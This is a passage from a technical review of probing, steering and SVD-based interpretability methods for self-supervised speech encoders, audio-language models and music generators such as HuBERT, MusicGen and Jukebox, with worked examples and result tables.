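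A second study, *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* by Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), compared eleven encoders using CCA with phoneme and word labels. It also measured how well single layers from two families of encoder worked as input to recognisers and similar systems. Across ten pairings of model and task, the rank correlation between a layer's CCA score for words and its task performance averaged 0.90. The scores therefore help engineers choose a layer, but they only show what a new model can get out of that layer, not what the encoder's own later layers use.

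### Why HuBERT differs from wav2vec 2.0

Profiles varied among the eleven encoders. Phoneme and word information dropped in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 but stayed high in those of HuBERT, a similar encoder. The two differ in their training objective, the rule that scores their predictions. Both are trained to fill in hidden frames, but wav2vec 2.0 chooses from a sample of candidates from the same recording, while HuBERT chooses from a complete list of sound clusters.

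wav2vec 2.0 learns its targets during training, whereas HuBERT gets them by clustering. HuBERT trains in two rounds, a process called iterative refinement. The first round uses clusters of simple acoustic features as targets. The second trains a new network, using clusters of the first network's activations as targets.

*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) separates the two explanations by using a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's objective. Huo and Dunbar trained this version and the ordinary one on the same targets, for two rounds of 250,000 updates each. The objective had little effect on the CCA scores, but the training round had a large one. After the first round, the word score peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level. After the second, it peaked at about 0.66 in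 layer 9 and stayed much higher through the last layer. Information about the speaker's identity, by contrast, dropped in the top layers after the second round.

More training alone does not explain this. Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as the two rounds combined, and it still resembled the first-round models. A third round of HuBERT raised the word score again and lowered the speaker score further. The finding covers only the smaller versions of these encoders, and other measures might show an effect of the objective.

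### When phonemes and prosody appear during training

Most layer studies examine only the fully trained encoder. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed every layer at points between 100 and 650,000 training updates. They tested for two properties of phonemes and three of prosody, which is the pitch, timing and emphasis of speech. The score for absolute pitch is R², the share of the variation in pitch that the probe explains. The other scores are F1, which combines how many of the probe's answers are right with how many true cases it finds. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

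| Property | Best score early in training | At 650,000 updates (HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0) | Best layer at the end (HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch | about 0.82 (10,000 updates) | 0.89 / 0.92 | 1 / 1 |
| High or low pitch for that speaker | about 0.74 (100 updates) | 0.85–0.86 for both | 7 / 5 |
| Which syllable has the stress | 0.58–0.60 (100 updates) | 0.87 / 0.88 | 7 / 8 |
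| Where phonemes begin and end | 0.65–0.68 (100 updates) | 0.76 / 0.79 | 4 / 1 |
| Which of 38 phonemes it is | about 0.18 (100 updates) | 0.76 / 0.83 | 9 / 8 |

Tanibata and colleagues found that phoneme boundaries appeared almost immediately, but phoneme identity took most of the training to emerge. They had considered that prosody might come first and phonemes later, as arguably happens in infants, but they conclude that the order depends on how directly a property is reflected in the sound. A boundary often coincides with an abrupt acoustic change, while the same phoneme can sound different from one word to the next.

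Stress fits this account less well, because its score in HuBERT was still rising late in training, from 0.75 at 50,000 updates to 0.87 at the end. The stress data are also limited to 4.6 minutes of speech from ten speakers. An encoder has learned very little after 100 updates, so the high early scores for boundaries and relative pitch may come mostly from the network's design and the recordings.

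Phoneme identity was easiest to read at layer 5 after 250,000 updates in HuBERT's first training round, and at layer 9 after the same number in the second, which kept the objective but used new targets. This result agrees with Huo and Dunbar.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can learn a task for itself from almost any activations that preserve the input. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used ELMo, a language model for text. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it for every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as

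selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly as well as it can classify, and the linear probe also memorises a good deal. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower linear-probe accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

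Critics object to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.48% on a control task, although another test had suggested the opposite. It questions whether a random task measures only the probe. If the activations identify each word, they already contain much of what the control task requires. Low selectivity is therefore hard to interpret, and a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats it as inconclusive.

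Control tasks are also hard to apply to phonemes. If a researcher gives each phoneme its own random label, the task is the original with the names changed, and a probe will do equally well on both. A simpler check is to use a weaker probe. Tanibata and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer for their main results, then repeated the phoneme test with linear ones. The best layer still moved from 5 to 9, so the shift doesn't depend on the probe's extra capacity.

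### What an untrained network can do

Even a network with random weights transforms its input, and a probe may decode the result more easily than the original. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) compared trained and untrained versions of three speech networks: a transformer and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from frame to frame. Frame-level phoneme probes clearly separated the trained and untrained versions of the transformer. In a recurrent network that matched spoken captions to pictures, the two versions' scores were close at every layer.

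Chrupała and colleagues suggest that a recurrent layer with random weights still mixes each frame with the ones just before it, which may help a linear probe. When they averaged the activations over a whole utterance and probed for which phonemes it contained, the probe did much better on the trained network than on the untrained one. Someone using only the frame-level probe would have concluded that training hardly mattered. Chrupała and colleagues recommend running every analysis on an untrained network as well.

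A high score can also come from training that has nothing to do with speech. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, studied the English "p". The "p" in "peak" comes with a puff of air, but the "p" in "speak" doesn't, so it sounds much like the "b" in "beak". One probe had to group the sounds by phoneme, putting "speak" with "peak", and another by the puff of air, putting "speak" with "beak". Probes on HuBERT were nearly perfect at both tasks, whether the model had been trained on speech or on other audio. Probes on a version with random weights did worse, but still better than chance.

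To make the differences clearer, Martin and colleagues reduced each vector to a few main components, 16 for the speech-trained and random versions and 8 for the other. They chose these numbers so that probes did well on easy distinctions, such as consonant against vowel, but badly at identifying whether a sound several phonemes away was a consonant or a vowel, which the frame should not contain enough information to determine. With these smaller vectors, the speech-trained version outperformed the other two. However, all the words came from one speaker, and Martin and colleagues suspect that the speaker's pronunciation affected some results.

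### Prosody that a model represents but ignores

Neither control shows whether a model uses what a probe finds. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examines this in four audio-language models, each of which connects a speech encoder to a text model. In the recordings, the same or nearly the same words are spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions, so the answer has to come from the voice.

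They began with linear probes on the encoders. Three of the models use an encoder like Whisper's, and one of these, DeSTA2.5-Audio, uses Whisper's encoder unchanged. On VESUS, a set of short phrases that actors read in four emotions, probes identified the emotion in 69–72% of clips at the point where these encoders pass their output to the text model. Probes on untrained encoders scored far lower. An encoder from a speech recogniser can therefore preserve emotion, even though transcription hardly requires it. The fourth model, Phi-4-multimodal, uses a different kind of encoder, which largely failed to preserve emotion on VESUS.

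Peng and Nuchged then applied the text model's own output layer to its earlier layers, just before the model answers, and checked whether words such as "question" or "angry" scored higher for the matching clips. In eight of eleven combinations of model and dataset, some late layer separated the categories well.

Finally, they compared the answers under three conditions: with only the transcript, with the audio, and with the transcript plus a written description of the tone. Recovery measures how much of the benefit of the written description the audio provides:

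recovery = (audio − transcript only) / (transcript with description − transcript only)

If a model finds 20% of the questions from the transcript, 80% with the description and 38% from the audio, its recovery is (38 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 30%.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
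| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded because it was in the training data | 59% |

Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the eleven cases as prosody that the model represents but underuses. The most striking case is DeSTA2.5-Audio. Its activations separated questions from statements perfectly, but its output was "statement" for every clip unless the tone was written out. The evidence for Audio Flamingo 3 on the same task is weaker. A linear probe extracted an estimated 0.23 bits out of a possible 1, with a margin of error of 0.28, so the true value could be zero.

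To test whether the information could affect the answer, they edited the activation vector h at the position where the model answers. For each pair of categories, they took the average vector for one, subtracted the average for the other, and added the difference d to h at a chosen strength α:

h ← h + αd

This shifted the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and category pair tested. With α = 2, the share of angry CREMA-D clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled angry rather than neutral rose from 37% to 100%. Replacing h with the vector from a clip of the opposite category also worked in both directions, and so did editing a few dozen sparse autoencoder features in 17 of the 18 combinations.

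These edits show that later layers can respond to the information, but not how much they normally do. Peng and Nuchged also chose the layer from which the model's output layer could best decode the category, so the edit may largely have made the answer word more likely. Strong edits also caused the model to label some neutral clips as angry, so they did not make it better at recognising emotion.

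Low recovery could also mean that a model gives words more weight than tone, which is sometimes reasonable. Peng and Nuchged examined only written answers and left out speech-to-speech models, which must produce prosody as well as process it. It is still an open question whether a speech generator can represent a tone of voice but fail to produce it.

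## What probes show about music generators, and what they cannot show

Labelled music is scarce, so engineers who build a music classifier often start from a network already trained on another music task. Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021), in *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, tested whether Jukebox, which OpenAI had built only to generate music, could serve as that starting point.

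### Jukebox as a music classifier

Castellon and colleagues fed finished recordings to Jukebox's largest transformer, with the artist and genre fields set to "unknown", and saved its activations. The transformer has 72 layers, each producing 4,800 numbers for every token, so a 24-second clip gives more than 10 gigabytes of data. They averaged over time and kept only layer 36, which left 4,800 numbers per clip. In their trials the middle layers had worked best, as they often do in language models.

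They then trained probes, either linear or with one hidden layer, to predict tags, genre, key and emotion. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on three networks built for music classification and on two sets of handcrafted features, chroma and MFCCs, which are computed from the sound with fixed formulas. Chroma measures the energy in each of the twelve pitch classes (all Cs, all C sharps and so on). MFCCs summarise the overall shape of the spectrum, which has more to do with timbre than with pitch.

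| Input to the probe | Genre | Key | Emotional intensity | Positive or negative emotion | Average over the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | 32.8 | 56.5 | 29.3 | 5.9 | 38.7 |
| MFCCs | 44.8 | 14.6 | 47.9 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| CLMR (learns by comparing clips) | 68.6 | 14.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| MusiCNN (learns from tags) | 79.0 | 12.8 | 70.3 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| Jukebox | 79.7 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 69.9 |

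The gap is widest for key. Answering "F minor" every time would score 15.0, so the classification networks had retained almost no information about key. MusiCNN's training tags don't include key, and Castellon and colleagues suspect that CLMR lost it because its training data included transposed copies of clips. Key is more useful to a generator because it affects which notes are likely to come next.

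The comparison is limited because Jukebox received artist and genre labels during training, so its genre score doesn't come from sound alone. The networks also differ in size and in how much music they learned from, and Castellon and colleagues do not claim that training a generator is the best way to prepare a classifier. Still, the result shows that a generator's activations can contain more information about a recording than the activations of a network trained to label recordings.

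### SynTheory

Musical properties are often correlated in real recordings, so a probe for key might succeed partly because certain instruments or styles favour certain keys. Wei and colleagues therefore built SynTheory, seven synthetic datasets that each isolate one concept. The datasets for notes, intervals, scales, chords and chord progressions use 92 instruments and a constant rhythm. Those for tempo and time signature use five click or drum sounds and no melody.

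Wei and colleagues recorded the activations for each four-second clip by teacher forcing, as described earlier, and averaged them over time. They trained a separate probe for every layer and reported the best layer for each concept. They also probed the output of EnCodec's encoder, before the quantiser turns it into tokens, and a combination of spectrograms, MFCCs and chroma. The scores below are accuracies, except for tempo, which is measured by R². The tempo test clips were all slower or faster than any clip used in training.

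| Concept (number of classes) | Clips | Jukebox | MusicGen small | MusicGen medium | MusicGen large | EnCodec | Handcrafted features combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (12) | 9,848 | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.941 |
| Intervals (12) | 39,744 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| Scales (7) | 15,456 | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.972 |
| Chord quality (4) | 13,248 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.992 |
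| Chord progressions (19) | 20,976 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 4,025 | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Time signature (8) | 1,200 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.833 |
| Average | | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.701 | 0.936 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the models encode concepts from music theory. The transformers' scores are high, and well above those of the codec that supplies their tokens. But the handcrafted features, which involve no learning, average 0.936, above the medium and large versions of MusicGen and just below the small one. Chroma alone scores higher than all three MusicGen models on notes, scales and chord quality. So for most of these concepts, a high score shows that the information in the sound is still easy to extract after passing through the model, but not that the model has learned anything a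 simple formula couldn't compute.

Chord progressions are the best candidate for evidence of learned musical structure. Six of the nineteen progressions contain the same four chords in different orders, such as I–V–vi–IV and vi–IV–I–V (the numerals give each chord's place in the key). Averaging the notes over a full cycle gives the same result for all six. The handcrafted features preserve some of the order because they include statistics on how the sound changes from frame to frame. In a transformer, the activations at the fourth chord can depend on the first three, so information about order can survive the averaging. The small MusicGen scores 0.942 on chord progressions, and the handcrafted features score 0.868. However, a transformer with random weights would also mix earlier chords into later positions, and Wei and colleagues did not test an untrained model.

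The smallest MusicGen scores highest of the three, which is also surprising. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may encode the concepts more efficiently. The probes could also explain the result. The team searched over 216 combinations of probe settings for the codec and the handcrafted features, but used one fixed combination for the transformers to save computing time. That combination may not have suited every model equally well.

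### Why the type of probe matters for chords

That fixed combination was a network with a hidden layer of 512 neurons, so the scores for Jukebox and MusicGen don't show that a linear probe could read the same concepts. The difference between linear and nonlinear probes can matter a lot, as it does for chord quality (whether a chord is major, minor, diminished or augmented).

Suppose that an activation vector has twelve numbers, one per pitch class, each 1 if the note is in the chord and 0 if not. A linear probe gives each pitch class a weight and adds up the weights of the notes it finds. There are twelve major chords, one on each root. Every pitch class belongs to exactly three of them: it is the root of one, the third of another and the fifth of another. Adding up the scores of all twelve major chords therefore counts every weight three times:

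total score of the major chords = 3 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₂)

The same is true of the twelve minor chords, so the two groups have the same average score, and no choice of weights can put every major chord above every minor one. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them, because one neuron can respond to C, E and G together and another to C, E flat and G.

*Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs* (Ma and Xia, 2024) reports that, for single chords, chord quality is poorly linearly separable in MusicGen's activations. This is compatible with the 0.99 score in SynTheory, because the information can be present without lying along one direction. When Ma and Xia added direction vectors for other musical concepts to the residual stream, the probes improved substantially, even with an edit to just one head across all layers. Those improved scores come from the edited model, so they don't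 show whether MusicGen normally does anything equivalent.

*Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?* (Ma, Li and Xia, 2024) compared MusicGen with MERT, an encoder that does not generate music. Both models represented pitch and chord root, more strongly in deeper layers. Both preserved pitch better than instrument timbre, and chord root better than chord quality. Because the results are so similar, probes of this kind may be measuring how both models process the music they receive.

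Other researchers have used probes to narrow down where in a model a property appears. Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads*, probed MusicGen one head at a time and found that certain heads were particularly good at distinguishing specific musical characteristics. Probes can also supply directions for steering a model. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) uses probes trained on SynTheory for this, and *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* uses linear probes to steer a diffusion model.

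### Artist identity in song lyrics

Some properties of a song, such as the artist whose lyrics it uses, are harder to compute from the input than its chords. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ACE-Step 1.5, an open model that turns lyrics into songs, represents whose lyrics it has been given. Such a representation might help to explain why song generators sometimes imitate artists or reproduce songs from their training data. In ACE-Step 1.5, an eight-layer encoder processes the lyrics, and a diffusion transformer generates the audio while drawing on the encoder's output through cross-attention.

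One study collected 2,000 songs by 100 artists in five genres and replaced artists' own names in the lyrics with similar-sounding words. It then generated a song from each set of lyrics, with no style description, and trained linear probes to predict the original artist.

| What the probe or classifier used | Accuracy (chance is 1%) |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 8.5% |
| The lyric encoder's input vectors | 15.3% |
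| The lyric encoder's output | 34.4% |
| The encoder's output as it enters cross-attention | 29.2% |
| The generated audio, as embedded by MuQ-MuLan | 10.9% |
| The original recordings, as embedded by MuQ-MuLan | 44.9% |

MuQ-MuLan, like CLAP, embeds music and text in one space. With CLAP itself, accuracy on the generated audio was only 4.3%.

Genre could explain part of this, since the probes also identified a song's genre from the encoder's output 76.4% of the time. So Vohra and colleagues repeated the test within each genre, among its 20 artists, where chance is 5%. Accuracy ranged from 33.8% for country to 58.5% for hip-hop, so the probes must be detecting more than genre. In hip-hop, word counts alone gave 40.3% accuracy, which suggests that distinctive vocabulary explains much of the result there.

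They attribute the rise from 15.3% to 34.4% to what the encoder learned in training. They had no untrained copy of the encoder as a control, so some of the rise could also come from the encoder's design.

The result for the generated audio is the most interesting because it shows that something related to the artist reaches the sound. This may be the lyrics rather than musical style, since the recordings contain the sung words and an audio embedding may pick up traces of them. Vohra and colleagues define artist identity as the label attached to the lyrics and do not claim that the songs sound like the artist. They also did not edit the artist information to see whether the song changed.

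Their study also gives an example of how averaging can mislead. ACE-Step has an optional language model that writes a caption for the song. When it is switched on, the caption's vectors join those of the lyrics in one sequence. The probe's accuracy on the average of that sequence was only 8.5%, even though the lyric encoder's own output had not changed. Vohra and colleagues point out that the extra vectors may have diluted the average. Accuracy on the generated audio barely moved, from 10.9% to 10.1%.

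### Recognising and planning

The lyrics are complete before ACE-Step generates any sound, and SynTheory's clips were complete before MusicGen processed them. In both cases the probe tests for a property of the model's input, and classifiers recognize such properties too. The question particular to generators is whether they also plan, that is, whether they settle some feature of the music before they produce it.

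A music generator has to recognize the key of what it has generated so far in order to stay in it. If a probe finds "C major" in MusicGen's activations ten seconds into a piece, those activations may represent the key of the last ten seconds or the key the model will use for the next ten. The probe can't distinguish between the two in a piece that never changes key, because both are C major.

Averaging activations over time makes it even harder to tell a response from a plan. If drums enter in the third of four stretches of a clip, an activation with the values 0, 0, 0, 4 follows them and could be a response to them. An activation with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 comes before the drums and could be part of a plan. Both average 1, so a probe trained on averages can't distinguish them. A test for planning therefore has to keep the time of each activation.

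### How to probe for planning

Take the question of whether drums will enter in the next four seconds. An analyst could test MusicGen for this as follows:

1. Let the model generate several thousand pieces, and save its activations at every step. Recordings by human musicians won't do, because the model did not choose what happens in them.
2. Use a drum detector to label when drums first enter each piece.
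3. Pick moments before any drums have entered. For each moment t, give the probe the activation vector hₜ and train it to predict whether drums will enter in the next four seconds.
4. Train a baseline to make the same prediction from the prompt and the audio up to t.
5. Compare the two on new pieces, and repeat with longer and shorter gaps between t and the event.

The baseline in step 4 is essential because music is predictable. Any experienced listener can tell from the build-up in a dance track that drums are coming. If the probe predicts the drums no better than a model given only the audio of the build-up, its result is not evidence that the generator planned them.

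Choosing the baseline is harder than it looks. MusicGen computes hₜ entirely from the prompt and the tokens up to t, so hₜ can't contain any information about the future that these lack. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

I(hₜ ; future) ≤ I(prompt and past tokens ; future)

A perfect baseline would therefore always match or beat the probe, since it could even run a copy of MusicGen to predict what usually comes next. The test is informative only if the baseline has limited power. It then measures whether MusicGen has already turned the past audio into a forecast that a simple probe can read. A good baseline would be the same kind of probe trained on the activations of a music recogniser of similar size, given only the audio up to t. If this baseline does as well as the probe on MusicGen, recognition is enough to explain the result.

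Other shortcuts need controls of their own.

| What could raise the probe's score | Control |
|---|---|
| The property is already present and simply continues | Test only moments when it is absent, as in step 3 |
| The prompt gives the answer ("quiet intro, then drums") | Use the same prompt for every piece, or give it to the baseline |
| Neighbouring moments in a piece are nearly identical | Keep each piece entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set |
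| The network's design helps, even without training | Probe an untrained copy |
| MusicGen has begun a frame but not finished its four tokens | Start the prediction window at least four frames (80 milliseconds) after t |

The prompt is a particular problem when probing speech models. CosyVoice3 receives the whole sentence in advance, so a probe that predicts the next word may only be recovering the input text. Pitch or timing would be a better target, as long as the baseline also uses the text.

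Chance also limits how accurate any probe can be, since MusicGen samples its tokens. The analyst can estimate this limit by returning to t and generating several continuations with different seeds. Suppose the analyst generates ten continuations for each of four openings, and drums enter in 9, 8, 2 and 1 of them. The best strategy is to predict drums for the first two openings and no drums for the others, which is right 85% of the time. If the baseline reaches 70% and the probe 79%, the probe closes (79 − 70) / (85 − 70) = 60% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. A real study would need many more openings and continuations, since ten continuations are too few to estimate a probability well.

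If drums enter in about half of the continuations, whether they would enter was still undetermined at t, and there was no plan for the probe to find. The analyst could repeat this at successively later moments to see when the outcome becomes nearly certain and whether the probe's accuracy rises at the same time.

### When a forecast is only a by-product

Even a successful probe would not show why an activation predicts later output. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible reasons in text models. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is no use for the current token because it will help later. In the breadcrumbs case, the model computes only what the current token needs, and this happens to be useful later as well. The key of a piece could easily be a breadcrumb, since it helps with both the next note and the final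 chord.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how they trained models. In ordinary training, an error at step 50 can adjust what the model computes at step 10, which encourages the model to prepare for later steps. They trained "myopic" models in which this can't happen, so the computation at each step is trained only for that step's prediction. If the ordinary model performs much better than the myopic one, the difference comes from pre-caching.

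They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and usually just has to return it. Occasionally it has to return this sum instead:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n and storing it helps, although the value is not needed at position n itself. Linear probes found this value in the ordinary model after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. When the sum was needed one time in ten, the ordinary model's error was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

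In real language models the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones, including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The same may not hold for music. To test this, researchers would have to train ordinary and myopic versions of a music generator, which is far more work than training a probe.

Some evidence suggests that MusicGen works mostly from local context. *When Noise Lowers the Loss* (2026) found that MusicGen's prediction error responds more strongly to brief disruptions of texture than to damage to the larger musical content. This evidence is indirect, since a plan could exist and still have little effect on the average token.

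### The closest studies so far

The closest studies use symbolic music, where the tokens stand for notes and a researcher can name the event to be predicted. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, tested a model called Aria on Bach chorales that stopped just before the last chord of a cadence, the formula that closes a phrase. In major keys, Aria continued with the expected home chord 87.5% of the time. This fell to 51.4% when they lowered one note of the preceding chord by a semitone.

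They then copied Aria's activations at the last token from the altered version into the original, one layer at a time. From about layer 6 onwards, the first new note increasingly matched the altered version. So the activations just before a chord affect which chord follows. But the chord comes immediately, and by the final layer an activation amounts to the prediction of the next token, so copying it is bound to change that token. The experiment gives evidence about how a choice forms within one step, but little about whether the model made the choice several bars earlier.

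Silberschein and colleagues also trained linear probes at the end of each bar. Accuracy at distinguishing major from minor peaked at 82.1% around layers 8 and 9, while accuracy for the exact key rose in later layers and reached 65.5% at layer 15. Mode and key are properties of the whole chorale that can already be identified from the preceding bars, so these probes test recognition.

In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) likewise had two models that write music as text predict the root of a final chord not yet in the input. Cutting fewer than 6% of the attention links between tokens removed most of that ability. The root was again the very next token.

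There appears to be no completed study of the kind described above for models that generate music as audio. Silberschein and colleagues describe earlier probing work as limited to static attributes such as chord and key. An unsigned and unreviewed web post, *Uncovering Long-Term Memory in MusicGen*, outlines an attempt to find activations in the small version of MusicGen that predict the return of a motif many seconds later. It describes the data and software for the test but reports no evidence that these activations exist.

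## Singular value decomposition of activations and weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes a matrix of recorded activations or a layer's weights and produces a list of directions in order of strength. Unlike a probe, which can only find a property that a researcher has thought of and labelled, SVD needs no labels. The researcher then has to find out what, if anything, each direction means.

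### A worked example

SVD expresses a matrix W as the product of three others:

W = UΣVᵀ

In the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are output directions. (The ᵀ means that V's rows and columns are swapped.) The directions in each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Σ has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal, from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. W turns an input along the first input direction into a vector along the first output direction, σ₁ times as long.

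Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its input directions are the ones that WᵀW stretches without turning, and the stretching factors are the squares of the singular values:

WᵀW = [[10, 6], [6, 10]]

WᵀW × (1, 1) = (16, 16) = 16 × (1, 1)

WᵀW × (1, −1) = (4, −4) = 4 × (1, −1)

The singular values are therefore √16 = 4 and √4 = 2. Scaled to length 1, the input directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The output directions are the same, since W × (1, 1) = (4, 4) and W × (1, −1) = (2, −2).

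The decomposition splits W into two simpler matrices:

[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = 4 × [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + 2 × [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

Each of these takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by the singular value, and outputs the result along the matching output direction. For the input (2, 0), the first gives (4, 4) and the second gives (2, −2). Their sum is (6, 2), the same as W's output.

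The input and output directions coincide here only because W is symmetric. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns (0, 1) into (3, 0), which is at a right angle to it. The input and output directions also differ in most of a network's matrices. Researchers often say that a component "reads" from the residual stream and "writes" to it, so the rest of this section uses "read directions" for input directions and "write directions" for output directions.

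### Activations or weights

To decompose activations with principal component analysis (PCA), a researcher builds a matrix with one row per time step and one column per dimension of the residual stream, then subtracts the average row from every row. The directions in V are then the principal components, along which the activations vary most. A component's share of the total variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Unlike PCA, which uses one set of vectors, canonical correlation analysis looks for directions that two sets share.

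Subtracting the average activation before the decomposition can change which direction has the largest singular value. Suppose the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) are two activations. Before subtraction, the direction with the largest singular value is (1, 1), which only reflects what the two activations have in common. Subtracting their average, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so all the variation is along (1, −1).

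Decomposing weights requires no recordings. Each attention head has a query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one step attends to another, and a value-output matrix, which determines what the head copies. In the small version of MusicGen, each layer splits 1,024 dimensions evenly among 16 heads, so each head's matrices have at most 64 nonzero singular values. The value-output matrices of the 384 self-attention heads would give up to 24,576 pairs of read and write directions.

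The weights determine what a component could do with any input, including inputs that never occur, while the activations show only what happened on a particular set of recordings.

### Speaker, phone and tone in speech encoders

Speech researchers have used PCA on activations to test whether encoders represent different properties separately. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined six trained encoders, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, on recordings of 40 English speakers. They averaged the activation vectors for each of 39 phones (speech sounds) and ran PCA on the 39 averages. They also ran PCA on a set of averages with one per speaker.

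They then removed the speaker directions from the phone averages one at a time, starting with the strongest, and tracked how much variance among the phones remained. Their measure, cumulative residual variance (CRV), averages the remaining variance, giving more weight to the speaker directions that explain more variance. A score of 1 means the speaker and phone directions are perpendicular.

In the example below, 80% of the variance among phones is along direction a and 20% is along b. Speakers vary along directions c and d, which account for 75% and 25% of their variance. All four directions are perpendicular to each other.

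| Speaker directions (75%, 25%) | Phone variance left after removing the first | After removing both | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, d | 100% | 100% | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1 |
| c, a | 100% | 20% | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 |
| a, c | 20% | 20% | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20 |

All six trained encoders had high scores. Within each encoder, layers with higher scores tended to give better linear phone probes, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 for the five transformers. How evenly the phone averages spread across directions predicted probe quality better, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.90 in the trained encoders.

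A high score is partly to be expected, because unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Forty speaker averages can vary along at most 39 directions, and removing 39 random directions from a 768-dimensional space would leave about 95% of the phone variance on average. An untrained HuBERT also reached fairly high scores in its last layers. The low score of an untrained CPC-big, a recurrent encoder, may be more informative. Its strongest speaker and phone directions almost coincided, but they were separate in the trained version.

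*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) extended this to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They tested each model on all four languages and on Thai. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, a syllable's tone, or pitch pattern, can change a word's meaning. Phone and speaker directions were again largely perpendicular, whatever the training language. Tone directions were largely perpendicular to both, but a little less so.

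The idea behind this work is that properties that vary independently in speech are represented along perpendicular directions. Gubian and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the tone of a syllable can be predicted from a phone in it, on a scale where 0 means the two are independent.

| Part of the syllable | Mandarin | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consonants | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
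| Vowel | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| Final consonants | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.179 |

Phones and tones are most independent in Mandarin and least independent in Thai. The models' tone and phone directions were also closest to perpendicular in Mandarin and furthest from perpendicular in Thai. Gubian and colleagues acknowledge that three languages are too few to establish a link between a language's structure and the angle between these directions.

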